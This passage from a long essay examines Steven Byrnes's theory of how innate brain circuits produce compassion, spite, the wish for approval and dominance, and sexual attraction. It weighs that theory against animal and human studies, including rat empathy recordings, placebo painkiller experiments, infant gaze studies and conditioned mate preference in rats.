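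A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the right surroundings might be enough to teach an animal to care about others. In a very social species, a young animal eats better when those around it are content, so another's happiness predicts reward. Byrnes answered that people abandon childhood lessons when their circumstances change. He learned as a child not to drive, then started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. By the same logic, people who cared about their parents only because they depended on them should stop caring once they can support themselves.

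### Reading a feeling without learning from it

Byrnes's own solution is to switch off learning at the right moments. As described earlier, he thinks certain predictors learn only while a person is attending to their own bodily sensations. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* combines this with the detection of conspecifics:

1. Marco's cry triggers Ana's social attention reflex, and her attention turns to him.
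2. For a fraction of a second, the reflex also withdraws her attention from her own body. The parts of her cortex that represent bodily feelings normally have to match the signals from her body. During the lapse they don't, so they settle on whatever feeling best fits what she sees and knows about Marco, which is pain.
3. A predictor that has learned to recognise her own pain from these parts of the cortex now fires. Because she is not attending to her body, it does not learn from the missing pain signal.
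4. An innate circuit receives the predictor's output while the reflex is active. This combination indicates that someone else is in pain.

The predictor in this scheme receives input about feelings but not about whose they are. If it learned all the time, it could not separate the two cases the way Ana's predictor did above. If her own injuries and those she witnessed were equally common, its single weight for "pain" would stay near 0.5, and it would underestimate her own pain.

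Other predictors can respond differently to the same person. In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss whose visits stress an employee. A predictor that uses visual input learns to forecast the employee's own stress when Zoe approaches. A second predictor, which uses the cortex's representation of bodily feelings, is unaffected by this history but responds if Zoe herself seems stressed. The innate circuits receive both outputs, so they have separate information about how the employee feels and how Zoe seems to feel. Byrnes guesses that the first predictor is in the amygdala and the second is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

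According to Byrnes, people could briefly lose touch with their own bodies whenever they look at someone and not notice, because shifts of attention this short are very hard to detect. Byrnes adds that people routinely overlook large changes in a scene while believing they see all of it. The process also requires much less than empathy in the everyday sense. A learned association between Marco's expression and the concept of pain is enough, so Ana does not have to imagine being him.

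The mechanism works only for feelings. Ana can work out that Marco is looking at a saxophone, but her hypothalamus can't use that information because it has no circuits for saxophones. It does have circuits for pain, arousal and body temperature, so it can use the signal from a predictor of any of these. If Byrnes is right, innate social reactions can depend directly on what another person seems to feel, but not on what they see or believe.

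### Compassion and spite

Registering Marco's pain does not yet give Ana a reason to help, since a torturer also needs to know when a victim is suffering. Byrnes proposes an innate setting that ranges from friend to enemy and determines what the reading does. With a positive setting, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. With a negative setting, the signs reverse, which produces spite and schadenfreude. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but its logic is roughly:

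reward = friend-or-enemy setting × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose a burn counts as −0.8 on the pleasure scale and importance is 1 for both men. If Ana's setting for Marco is 1, his burn gives her a reward of −0.8. If her setting for Piotr is −0.5, the same burn to Piotr gives her +0.4. Importance is the sudden bodily arousal she feels on recognising someone. Byrnes introduced it because people can feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's moods.

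Byrnes gives less detail about where the setting comes from. He suggests that it shifts towards "friend" when good things happen in someone's company, such as when that person brings food, and that learned predictors then store it. He expects many other innate circuits to contribute. He doesn't know where the neurons for the setting are, but he expects them to form two groups that inhibit each other, as those for hunger and fullness do in the hypothalamus.

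This kind of circuit overcomes Byrnes's own objection about chocolate. His 2025 essay *Social drives 1* explains why, using the example of a spider that has moved out of sight. If only visible spiders caused a penalty, a person could end the penalty by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders are harmless. But if a predictor can trigger the innate reaction, the thought of a hidden spider brings a real penalty, so the person keeps avoiding the place. Similarly, the thought of Marco suffering brings Ana a real penalty each time, so the part of her brain that estimates value has no mistake to correct. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces the drive for approval, because when we register someone's feelings, that person is often thinking about us.

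Millidge cites a study that gives some support to the idea that the brain registers a feeling first and adjusts its response afterwards. Researchers recorded brain activity in Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents and found an initial empathic response to both groups. The response to the other group then fell, while the response to their own group grew. Millidge attributes the change to learning in the cortex, because genes cannot specify who will belong to which group. Byrnes's circuit should produce pleasure at an enemy's pain when the setting is strongly negative, but a weaker empathic response does not show that.

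### Why people don't just look away

If a friend's suffering is unpleasant, the easiest remedy is to think about something else. A commenter on Millidge's essay raised this objection, using hamburgers as an example. The commenter liked eating them but expected to be disgusted by how they are made, and so never thought about it.

Byrnes agrees that people do this. *Social drives 1* describes other ways to avoid the penalty, such as coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not fully a person, or deciding that they are actually fine. He uses these to explain compassion fatigue and dehumanisation. He is puzzled that anyone keeps their attention on the sufferer. He suggests that anxiety holds attention on a problem even when the person would rather look away, and that love and a general drive to be with others also help. People also enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate,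 because others admire compassion.

These answers are plausible, but most rely on motives outside the compassion circuit, so that circuit alone would not reliably make people kind. Helping does have one advantage over looking away, because solving Marco's trouble removes the cause of Ana's discomfort. If she ignores it today, she may have to ignore it again tomorrow.

### Cells that respond to both kinds of pain

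Byrnes's guess about the cingulate cortex fits recordings from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) used probes to record neurons in 17 rats while each rat watched another receive foot shocks, while it felt a painful laser on its own paws or tail, and while it heard a tone it had learned to fear.

The researchers followed 84 cells through all three situations. Of these, 73 responded to at least one situation, and 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Twenty-eight of the 59 also responded to the laser and 14 to the tone, but only three responded to both the laser and the tone. The cells that responded to both the other rat's experience and the observer's own were therefore fairly selective, and more of them responded to the observer's pain than to its fear.

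Carrillo and colleagues also trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the cells' activity. Without further training, the program could estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between its estimates and the true values. A program trained on the laser performed poorly on the other rat's shocks, with a correlation of 0.13. When the researchers used only 11 cells that responded to both the shocks and the laser, a program trained on either one could estimate the other. The overlap is therefore partial, since some cells that signal a rat's own pain carry little information about another rat's.

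The shared response might not require a concept of pain. Rats react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have received shocks themselves, which fits the idea that their predictors learn from their own pain. But a rat that gets a shock also hears itself squeak, and could learn to associate squeaks with pain. Another rat's squeak would then alarm it much as a tone it had learned to associate with shocks would. Carrillo and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They predict that earlier experience with the laser, which does not make rats squeak, would prepare rats to respond to another rat's shocks less well than earlier experience with shocks would.

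In the same recordings, activity in the region was weaker during the last five of the other rat's shocks than during the first five, but the response to the laser did not decline. Ordinary learning would produce this difference, because the observer feels no pain after another rat gets a shock. If learning is off at such moments, as Byrnes proposes, the decline needs another explanation. The rats may have got used to the noise or paid less attention to it.

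Silencing the region with a drug made rats freeze less when they saw another rat get a shock, but not when they heard the feared tone. *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Mediates State-Dependent Prioritization of Distressed Conspecifics* (2026) describes experiments in mice, which normally spent more time with a stressed companion than with calm ones. Using light to inhibit excitatory neurons in the same region for the first two minutes of a social test abolished this preference. The inhibition had no effect on observers that were stressed themselves, apparently because stress had already blunted their response. This would fit Byrnes's account if a stressed animal cannot easily withdraw attention from its own body, though the experiment did not test that.

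The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, also contributes. *Dysfunction of the paraventricular thalamus–prelimbic cortex circuit underlies maternal separation–induced deficits* (2025) studied pain contagion, in which an animal becomes more sensitive to pain after being with a companion in pain. Silencing a group of cells in the thalamus impaired contagion and made mice worse at distinguishing others' emotional states, without changing their movement or anxiety. These experiments show that particular cells are necessary for reacting to others' distress. They don't show that the cells first learned to predict the animal's own feelings.

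### Painkillers and brain scans in people

If people use some of the same processes to feel their own pain and to respond to other people's, reducing their own pain should also reduce that response. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain*, tested this with 102 volunteers. The researchers led 49 of them to believe that an inactive treatment was a strong painkiller. Each volunteer then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them.

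The treated group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other volunteers did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower and the unpleasantness of watching it 0.44 lower. Activity fell in parts of the insula and cingulate cortex that respond to both one's own pain and another person's. In a second experiment, 50 people received the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. Naltrexone removed the fake painkiller's effect on ratings of both their own pain and the other person's.

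Expectations could explain part of this. Someone who believes the shocks have become milder may judge them milder for everybody, although the researchers told the volunteers that the treatment would not affect the other person. To reduce the influence of expectations, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm gave 35 people naltrexone without telling them what it was (*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, 2026). These researchers expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy, but it reduced people's own pain from shocks by 0.43 standard deviations and their distress at another's pain by 0.36. Their ratings of how much pain the other person felt did not change significantly.

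The two reactions moved together, as expected if they share a process, but in an unexpected direction, so nobody yet understands what naltrexone did. Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies behind this work all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. The effect may also depend on how people encounter the pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), a study from the same group, found no reduction specific to bodily sensation.

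*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) found evidence against a shared process. The researchers scanned 28 people who felt painful heat and looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries happening to themselves. They then tested whether whole-brain activity patterns could distinguish more intense from less intense pain, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

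| Brain pattern | Accuracy for own pain | Accuracy for pain in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Developed to measure own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Developed to measure witnessed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither low figure differed reliably from chance, and the correlation between the patterns was −0.03. Similar activity in the insula or cingulate cortex may therefore reflect something both experiences share, such as arousal or general unpleasantness. This is a serious problem for the idea that people understand another's pain by fully reliving it.

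It is a smaller problem for Byrnes, whose mechanism needs only a brief signal from one group of predictors. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of thousands of neurons, and in rats the cells that respond to both kinds of pain are mixed with cells that don't. A picture of a hand may also be a worse trigger for the social attention reflex than a face or a cry. These arguments make the scans compatible with his theory, but also mean that such scans provide little support for it.

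### Which companions animals help

Rats provide some evidence that experience determines whom an animal treats as a friend. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) placed a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube, whose door only the free rat could open. The free rats were all from one white strain, and some of the trapped rats were from a black-and-white strain. Each pair met for an hour a day over 12 or 13 days.

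| Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|
| Cagemate of the same strain | 6 of 8 |
| Stranger of the same strain | 10 of 12 |
| Stranger of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Cagemate of the other strain | 5 of 7 |
| Stranger of the other strain, after the free rat had lived with one such rat | 8 of 12 |
| Stranger of the same strain, after the other strain had raised the free rat | 1 of 8 |
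| Stranger of the other strain, after that strain had raised the free rat | 5 of 8 |

Two weeks with a single rat of the other strain were enough to make most rats help strangers of that strain. Rats raised with the other strain rarely helped rats of their own strain, so genetic similarity alone did not produce the motive to help. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the rest, but the results fit a friend-or-enemy setting that depends on learning. Rats that did not open the door also fought more with the trapped rat once it was out.

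Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, reports that four of seven studies found that helping varied with strain or familiarity. Age may also matter. In one of the studies, adolescent rats shared as much with unfamiliar kinds of rat as with their own, but adults did not.

The free rat may have opened the door for company rather than out of compassion, since the two rats stayed in the arena together afterwards. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) found that rats opened the door more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which either motive could explain. Byrnes does not count the rats as evidence for his circuit. He notes that genes might simply make another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, in which case the helper would not need to represent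 the other rat's feelings.

Male mice normally show pain contagion with familiar mice but not with strangers. Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues (2020) found that blocking stress-hormone receptors in part of the prefrontal cortex was enough to produce contagion between strangers (*Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*). The capacity was apparently already present, and stress suppressed it. This is closer to Millidge's view that the brain often restrains a default response than to Byrnes's setting, which reverses the reward but leaves the reading of the other's feelings intact.

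*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (October 2026) identified cells that control a caring response. When researchers destroyed one type of cell in the central amygdala, mice were slower to groom cagemates in pain and groomed them less, but their general sociability did not change. Activating the same cells with light made mice approach and groom even cagemates that were not in pain. Because the cells can drive care without any sign of suffering, they probably act on information about another's pain that comes from elsewhere.

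Spite has much less support from animal research. Rodents threaten and attack each other, but these are fixed behaviours that don't require an enemy's suffering to be rewarding. Rats learn to open a door for a rat they like. Byrnes looked briefly for evidence on whether they also learn flexible ways to harm a rat they hate, and found none either way.

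## Approval, dominance and status

Ana can know that Marco is pleased without knowing whether he is pleased with her. The wish for approval and much of the pursuit of status depend on that difference.

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two kinds of status. Prestige is deference that people grant freely, as young boat-builders might to the best builder in the village. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, as when children hand their lunch money to a bully. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, still treat these as the two routes to status in their study of rural Colombian communities. Henrich and Gil-White think prestige began with learning. People who copied the most successful did better than those who copied at random, and flattering a skilled person got them more time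 near that person to watch and copy. The theory doesn't explain what makes being admired feel good.

### Cues an innate circuit could use

The best-studied cue is eye contact. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (Farroni and colleagues, 2002), babies two to five days old saw pairs of photographs of the same face, one looking at them and one looking away. The babies turned to the direct gaze more often and looked at it for longer. According to the review *Face Processing in Early Development*, the preference appears only when the face is upright and points straight ahead.

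That limit suggests a simpler explanation. Eyes looking straight ahead form two symmetrical dark spots, which may fit a newborn's crude face pattern better than eyes turned to one side. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, likewise attribute the preference to a mechanism below the cortex that draws attention to face-like patterns.

*Premises of social cognition* (Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues, 2020) tested the role of symmetry with films of women looking either into the camera or slightly above it, which both leave equal amounts of white on each side of the iris. Thirty-two newborns, about two days old, each watched a woman talk for 75 seconds. They looked at her for an average of 58.6 seconds if she looked at them and 33.1 seconds if she looked just above them. Afterwards, 12 of the 16 babies in the direct-gaze group looked longer at a photograph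 of her than at one of a stranger, compared with 6 of 16 in the other group.

Left-right symmetry cannot explain this result. However, each woman recorded the two versions separately, so her voice or expression may have differed between them. The babies had also spent at least a day among people who looked at them. Experience seems to affect later responses to gaze too. Vernetti and colleagues (2018) found that at 6 to 10 months, the brains of infants with sighted parents responded differently to direct and averted gaze, while those of infants with blind parents did not.

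The evidence on smiles and tone of voice is weaker. Parenting Science's *The social world of newborns* reports that newborns look longer at smiling faces than at fearful ones. It also describes an experiment in which newborns came to prefer only people who had both made eye contact and spoken to them in the sing-song style adults use with babies. These results show what attracts newborns' attention, which may not be what they find rewarding.

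Gentle touch is easier to connect to reward because it has its own sensors, nerve fibres in the skin that respond to stroking. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* groups their signals with pain and temperature as information about the body. Genes could therefore make a caress pleasant in the same way that they make food smell good.

Body size is one cue to rank. In many species, larger animals tend to outrank smaller ones, and rivals often make themselves look bigger before a fight. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) tested whether infants, 16 in each age group, expect size to decide a conflict. The infants watched a large and a small cartoon block, each with an eye and a mouth, cross a platform in opposite directions. The two then met in the middle and obstructed each other until one bowed down and slid aside. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers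 timed how long they looked when the large block yielded and when the small one did.

| Age | Looking time when the large block yielded | Looking time when the small block yielded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

The difference is clear only in the oldest group. At 10 months, it was just significant on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance, and would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. But a separate group of 11- to 16-month-olds also looked longer when the large block yielded. Infants showed no such difference when a block bowed alone or behind another block's back, so the conflict seems to have mattered. However, researchers have long questioned how reliable infants' looking times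 are and what they mean (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024).

The eight-month-olds' failure suggests that the expectation is either learned or slow to mature. Scientific American's *Infants Know That* (2011) mentions one experience that could teach it, having an older sibling who takes the infant's toys. By 9 to 12 months, the expectation involves more than size. *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships* (Pun, Birch and Baron, 2022) found that infants of this age expected a character with more allies to win only if the allies could see the conflict. A crude detector for large shapes could not take account of what the allies saw.

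Submissive posture has the weakest evidence in infants. The losing block bowed, but it also moved out of the way, which alone could have shown that it had yielded. Brey and Shutts (2015) found that children of 5 or 6 used posture, head angle and gaze to judge status, but younger children did not. Three-year-olds can already work out status from who makes the decisions and who gets more resources, according to *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*. Children therefore seem to learn how human postures indicate rank fairly late, although a toddler might shrink from a looming adult long before being able to judge who is in charge.

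### From eye contact to wanting to be liked

Byrnes thinks the human brainstem contains a detector for receiving eye contact. If Marco catches Ana's eye, he is almost certainly thinking about her, at least for a moment. He may not know she is there if she only overhears his voice or recognises his walk across the street. If he looks pleased during eye contact, the circuit that produces compassion rewards her for his pleasure while he is thinking about her. Over many such moments, she learns to want him to be pleased with her.

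That circuit's formula, given earlier, shows how this could happen. It multiplies the friend-or-enemy setting, the importance of the encounter and the other person's apparent pleasure. Suppose Ana's setting for Marco is 1 and his pleasure counts as 0.8. If importance is 1 when he looks at her, his pleasure gives her a reward of 0.8. If importance is 0.1 when she sees him laughing with someone across the room, the reward is 0.08. If a learned predictor has one input for "Marco is pleased" and another for "with me", their weights will settle at 0.08 and 0.72. Nine-tenths of the value then depends on his being pleased with her, although the circuit contains no concept of "me". A friend's report that Marco admires her would activate both inputs, even if Marco were in another city.

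Other signs of attention work the same way. Someone turning to face Ana can trigger the circuit even if they are wearing sunglasses, and so can someone saying "hey" to her. Byrnes expects detectors for being noticed to be very old, since a mouse should stop hiding and run once a fox has turned towards it.

However, eye contact shows only that Marco is thinking about Ana, not that she is the reason he is pleased. He might glance at her while laughing at someone else's joke, and the circuit would reward her then too. The circuit should produce a broader motive than a wish for his good opinion. This might be an advantage of the theory, because people also enjoy delivering good news they had nothing to do with.

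Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval. He thinks people with a lot of one often don't have a lot of the other, because different things trigger the circuit in different people. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to being addressed will get most of their social reward while others are thinking about them, and so will mainly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they react strongly to people in the background but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. The theory also predicts that people with low bodily arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, though Byrnes had not checked this and did not consider it a strong prediction.

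### Whose approval counts

Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. In his account, the body registers the stakes as arousal, which sets importance in the formula. For example, his nine-year-old son longs to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

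Some of this arousal may be innate. Byrnes suspects that people react to height because a tall person could win a fight. The rest is learned, for example when someone finds out that a certain manager decides on promotions. Byrnes thinks the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, controls arousal and can change it within half a second. Direct gaze also raises arousal. Guellaï and colleagues cite studies in which adults' skin conductance, heart rate and amygdala activity increased more when someone looked at them than when the person looked away. This fits the idea that eye contact strengthens the effect of approval, but the studies did not test whether arousal makes approval more rewarding.

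Byrnes's earlier example of Tom Hanks fits the new version poorly, because more is at stake with the obscure bureaucrat. Byrnes could reply that a film star causes more arousal regardless of the practical stakes. Researchers would need to measure arousal independently to test this, perhaps by pupil size. Otherwise "high stakes" might come to mean only that someone's approval is pleasing.

### Wanting to be feared

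The wish to be liked would lead people to seek prestige. Byrnes proposes a similar circuit that leads them to seek dominance. When another person seems afraid or submissive, this circuit adjusts the signal for arousal and produces a reward. Like the approval circuit, it acts most strongly when the other person is attending to Ana, so she would learn to want people to fear her in particular. The circuit has an evolutionary benefit because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without fighting.

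Byrnes is unsure whether to call this a drive to be feared or a drive to receive submission. He also notes that if a bully threatens both Ana and her friend, the circuit might wrongly reward Ana for her friend's fear, even though the bully caused it. He suggests that the circuit could switch off whenever Ana is afraid herself. That would not help if Ana accidentally frightens a friend. The compassion circuit should then make the friend's fear unpleasant while this circuit makes it rewarding, and Byrnes does not specify which effect would be stronger.

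The experiments with blocks don't test this proposal, because an infant can predict who will win a conflict without wanting to win. Even a child who does want to win may only want the toy.

### Approval as a learned reward

Approval might become rewarding without any special circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* explains how this could happen. A caregiver's moods are closely related to what happens to the child, since a happy parent tends to bring food, warmth and touch, while an angry one may shout. Infants can learn such relationships early, and they then come to value a parent's good mood in the same way that they come to like chocolate or fear a flame. Eventually approval is rewarding in itself, and the child does not have to work out what it might lead to.

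This explanation applies Heyes's conditioned reinforcement to approval. It needs innate responses only to things like food, warmth, touch and loud noise, so it requires fewer assumptions than Byrnes's account.

Byrnes's point about abandoned childhood lessons is an objection to this view, because adults who can provide for themselves should stop valuing approval if it was only a sign of food and comfort. But approval brings benefits throughout life. Friends who think well of Ana recommend her for jobs and help her move house, so her experience keeps confirming the lesson.

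Evolutionary arguments don't settle the matter either. The paper on social reinforcement points out that a parent's disapproval can stop a child eating a poisonous mushroom, and that reputation may have been the most valuable asset of foragers who could carry few possessions. These benefits could have favoured genes that make approval rewarding, but they would also have given children many chances to learn its value without such genes.

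Upbringing seems to be related to how people respond to social rewards. *Your smile won't affect me* links adults' brain responses when they expect to see a smile with how much antipathy their mothers showed them in childhood. The learned view predicts such a link, but Byrnes's account could also explain it, because his predictors learn from experience too. The genes that mothers pass on to their children could also contribute.

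More informative observations would separate approval from the benefits that usually accompany it.

| Observation | If an innate circuit rewards approval | If approval is a learned sign of other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval never brings any benefit | It stays rewarding as long as the person causes arousal | It loses value with experience |
| A caregiver's moods have no effect on the care a child receives | The child still wants the caregiver to be pleased with them | The child cares little about the caregiver's moods |
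| Someone shows approval while looking at the child or while looking away | Direct attention strengthens the effect, even if it predicts nothing else | Direct attention matters only if it has predicted better treatment |
| Researchers silence cells in the hypothalamus that respond to a companion's pleasure | The wish for approval weakens, while food remains rewarding | The wish for approval remains, or no such cells exist |

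In the first test, a new acquaintance's praise might please someone only because it resembles praise that used to bring benefits. Repeated praise from the same person would be a better test. If people learn to find praise rewarding, its effect should fade with repetition, whereas Byrnes's circuit would produce a reward each time.

### What brain scans can show

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people as they received money and as they gained a good reputation. The two rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum, which helps to predict reward. Saxe and Haushofer (2008), in *For Love or Money*, discussed this result alongside a study by Zink and colleagues and concluded that the striatum carries a common signal for money, praise and status. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* later found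 a similar overlap.

This is good evidence that a good reputation acts as a reward in the brain, but it doesn't show how reputation became rewarding. The response to money must be learned, since nobody is born wanting banknotes, and the response to reputation could be learned in the same way. But an innate approval circuit could produce the same activity, because it would also send its reward to the learning system. Wake and Izuma (2017) later argued in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* that the two rewards share a neural code. A shared code would be consistent with either a learned or an innate response to reputation, because the striatum may represent value in one way whatever its source. The scans also can't yet separate different kinds of social reward, according to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*.

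Several links in Byrnes's account have no direct neural evidence:

- a detector for eye contact in the human brainstem
- cells in the hypothalamus that signal another person's pleasure, or their fear
- a connection through which arousal strengthens the reward from approval
- a learned predictor that an innate approval signal has trained
- a circuit that makes another person's submission rewarding.

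The evidence for the view that approval becomes rewarding through learning is also incomplete. Recordings show that the amygdala comes to respond to a neutral cue much as it responds to the reward the cue predicts, but nobody has followed this process in a child whose parents' approval predicts food or comfort.

### People born blind

People born blind never see a smile, a bow or another person's eyes. If they want approval as much as sighted people do, as Patel assumed, no visual cue can be essential to that desire, and neither theory requires one. On the learned view, a blind infant can connect a parent's cheerful voice with food and a warm embrace. In Byrnes's account, a voice addressing the child can have the same effect as eye contact, because the speaker is thinking about the child at that moment. Byrnes did not discuss blindness, but touch could also have this effect, since someone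 who strokes a child's arm is usually attending to the child.

Byrnes's account may still predict a difference between blind and sighted children. Eye contact almost always means that someone is attending to you, whereas much of the speech a blind child hears is addressed to somebody else. If that speech also triggers the circuit, a larger share of the circuit's rewards will come when nobody is thinking about the child. By Byrnes's explanation of why people differ, this should shift the balance from wanting approval towards compassion. The shift might be small if children soon learn to recognise when someone is speaking to them, or if hearing their own name causes much more arousal than overhearing a conversation.

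Researchers could test this by comparing how hard blind and sighted people work for praise delivered by voice alone, and how strongly their bodies react to it. Equal responses would count against a large role for eye contact, but not against an innate wish for approval. To distinguish an innate wish from a learned one, the experiment would also have to vary whether the speaker's approval had ever benefited the listener.

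## Sexual attraction, kin avoidance and bonds with one partner

Animals chose mates long before reputations existed, so innate cues should be easier to find for sexual attraction than for approval. One such cue in mice is a single protein, darcin, which males release in their urine. Other mice have to touch the urine mark to detect darcin, because it does not evaporate. Roberts, Davidson and colleagues (2012), in *Pheromonal Induction of Spatial Learning in Mice*, found that a single contact with darcin made females prefer the place where they had touched it. They remembered the place for about 14 days and went there even when the scent was gone.

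Genes can specify a receptor for a protein, and the animal then learns to be attracted to a location that genes could not have specified in advance. However, the cue does not determine the whole response. Rival males also learned to prefer the place, presumably to compete with the male that had marked it.

Innate cues can also become less important with experience. According to Quintana Zunino, Jackson and colleagues (2014), the smell of a female in heat strongly attracts male rats during their first sexual encounters but tends to matter less afterwards.

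Nobody has shown that any chemical does in humans what darcin does in mice. *Hearing, touching, and multisensory integration during mate choice* (Lenschow, Mendes and Lima, 2022) describes a survey in which women said they valued smell above the other senses when first judging whether someone was attractive, while men said they valued smell and sight equally. But the survey doesn't identify a particular molecule, and people may have learned which smells they like.

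### Byrnes's three hypotheses

In August 2025, Byrnes suggested three ways in which innate circuits could produce attraction in people. In the simplest, the superior colliculus has detectors for certain body shapes, like the ones proposed for spiders, that connect directly to circuits for sexual attraction. Byrnes thinks a direct response to appearance is especially important in men.

His second hypothesis extends the brief empathetic reading that he uses to explain compassion. When a man looks at a woman, the parts of his cortex that normally represent the feel of his own body might briefly represent hers instead. Innate circuits could then read her size and shape from these areas, whose locations the genome can specify. Byrnes admitted he was still unsure of the details.

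The third hypothesis concerns status, and Byrnes applies it mainly to women. A sudden jump in bodily arousal on noticing or thinking about someone would cause attraction. A man's height or fame could produce this arousal. The arousal has to coincide with attention to him, and other conditions must hold, because a man who threatens a woman also causes arousal, but she sees him as an enemy. Byrnes already uses arousal to explain whose approval matters, so this hypothesis needs only about one more connection between groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

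The evidence for this is thin. Byrnes relied largely on popular stereotypes and his own experience as a man, and asked women to correct him. One reader doubted that the sexes differ so much, and recalled finding a woman extremely attractive because she had answered every question in the final of a quiz. Byrnes also cited an anecdote from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt attracted to a man on a date and then discovered that she was coming down with flu. He thinks the illness caused bursts of arousal that happened to come while she was paying attention to the man. Barrett herself thinks she misinterpreted her symptoms.

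An experiment at an amusement park came closer to a test. Cindy Meston and Penny Frohlich asked people to rate a photograph of someone of the opposite sex just before or just after a roller-coaster ride. Those leaving the ride gave higher ratings, but only if they had ridden with someone who was not a romantic partner. The effect was small, and one of the results barely reached statistical significance. The experiment is also an imperfect fit for Byrnes's hypothesis, because the arousal came from the ride rather than from the person in the photograph.

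### How rats learn whom to prefer

The psychologist James Pfaus and his colleagues have shown that experience can easily redirect attraction. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* (Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022) describes one of their experiments, in which some male rats met sexually receptive females that smelled of almond and unreceptive females that did not. When given a choice between a scented and an unscented female, both receptive, these males preferred to ejaculate with the scented one. Males trained with the scent on the unreceptive females preferred the unscented female, and males for which the scent had been unrelated to receptivity showed no preference.

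Male rats came to prefer females scented with almond, which has no natural connection with mating. They even came to prefer females that smelled of cadaverine, a chemical from rotting flesh that rats normally avoid. The preference formed only if the scented female was present just after ejaculation, which suggests that males learn it from the reward at that moment.

The cue can be an object instead of a smell. Quintana (2022), a commentary on *Hearing, touching, and multisensory integration during mate choice*, describes experiments in which rats mated with partners wearing a small jacket. After 14 training sessions, males preferred females in jackets. Females learned to prefer males in jackets only if males without jackets had been unreceptive during training.

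The reward depends on the brain's natural opioids. When males received naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, before each training session, they later preferred females without jackets. Injecting naloxone into the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes would first look for the social attention reflex, had the same effect. *Who, what, where, when (and maybe even why)?* (Pfaus, Kippin and colleagues, 2012) reports that morphine could also replace the natural reward. An injection during a male's first exposure to scented females was enough to create a preference for the scent.

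Experiments in rats suggest a solution to part of the symbol grounding problem. Nerves from the genitals follow fixed routes, so genes can make stimulation rewarding without specifying what a mate looks like. Researchers repeatedly stimulated sexually inexperienced female rats by hand near almond-scented gauze. The females later solicited almond-scented males more than unscented ones, but did not preferentially choose them for ejaculation.

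Shard theory could explain a preference built up this way, but another experiment fits Byrnes's learned predictors better. Males themselves wore a jacket during their first ten matings. When they were later tested without it, fewer ejaculated, and those that did were slower to mate. The feel of the jacket had apparently become one of the cues that produced sexual arousal itself.

First experiences have an especially strong effect. In another experiment, males mated once or five times with unscented females and then ten times with almond-scented ones. Neither group came to prefer the scent. Under the update rule described earlier, the unscented matings should only weaken the preference, because a male that already expects a reward from any female has less to learn about almond. With a learning rate of 0.2, the ten scented matings should give "almond" a weight of about 0.40 after one earlier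 mating and 0.16 after five, compared with 0.50 after none. For a single mating to prevent the preference, the male would have to learn much more from it than from later ones. Innate circuits might raise the learning rate during the first mating, or that mating might just be more exciting.

Even attraction to an animal's own species can depend on upbringing. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment in which sheep raised young goats and goats raised lambs. As adults, the fostered animals preferred to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species, although they had also spent time with their own species. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in males.

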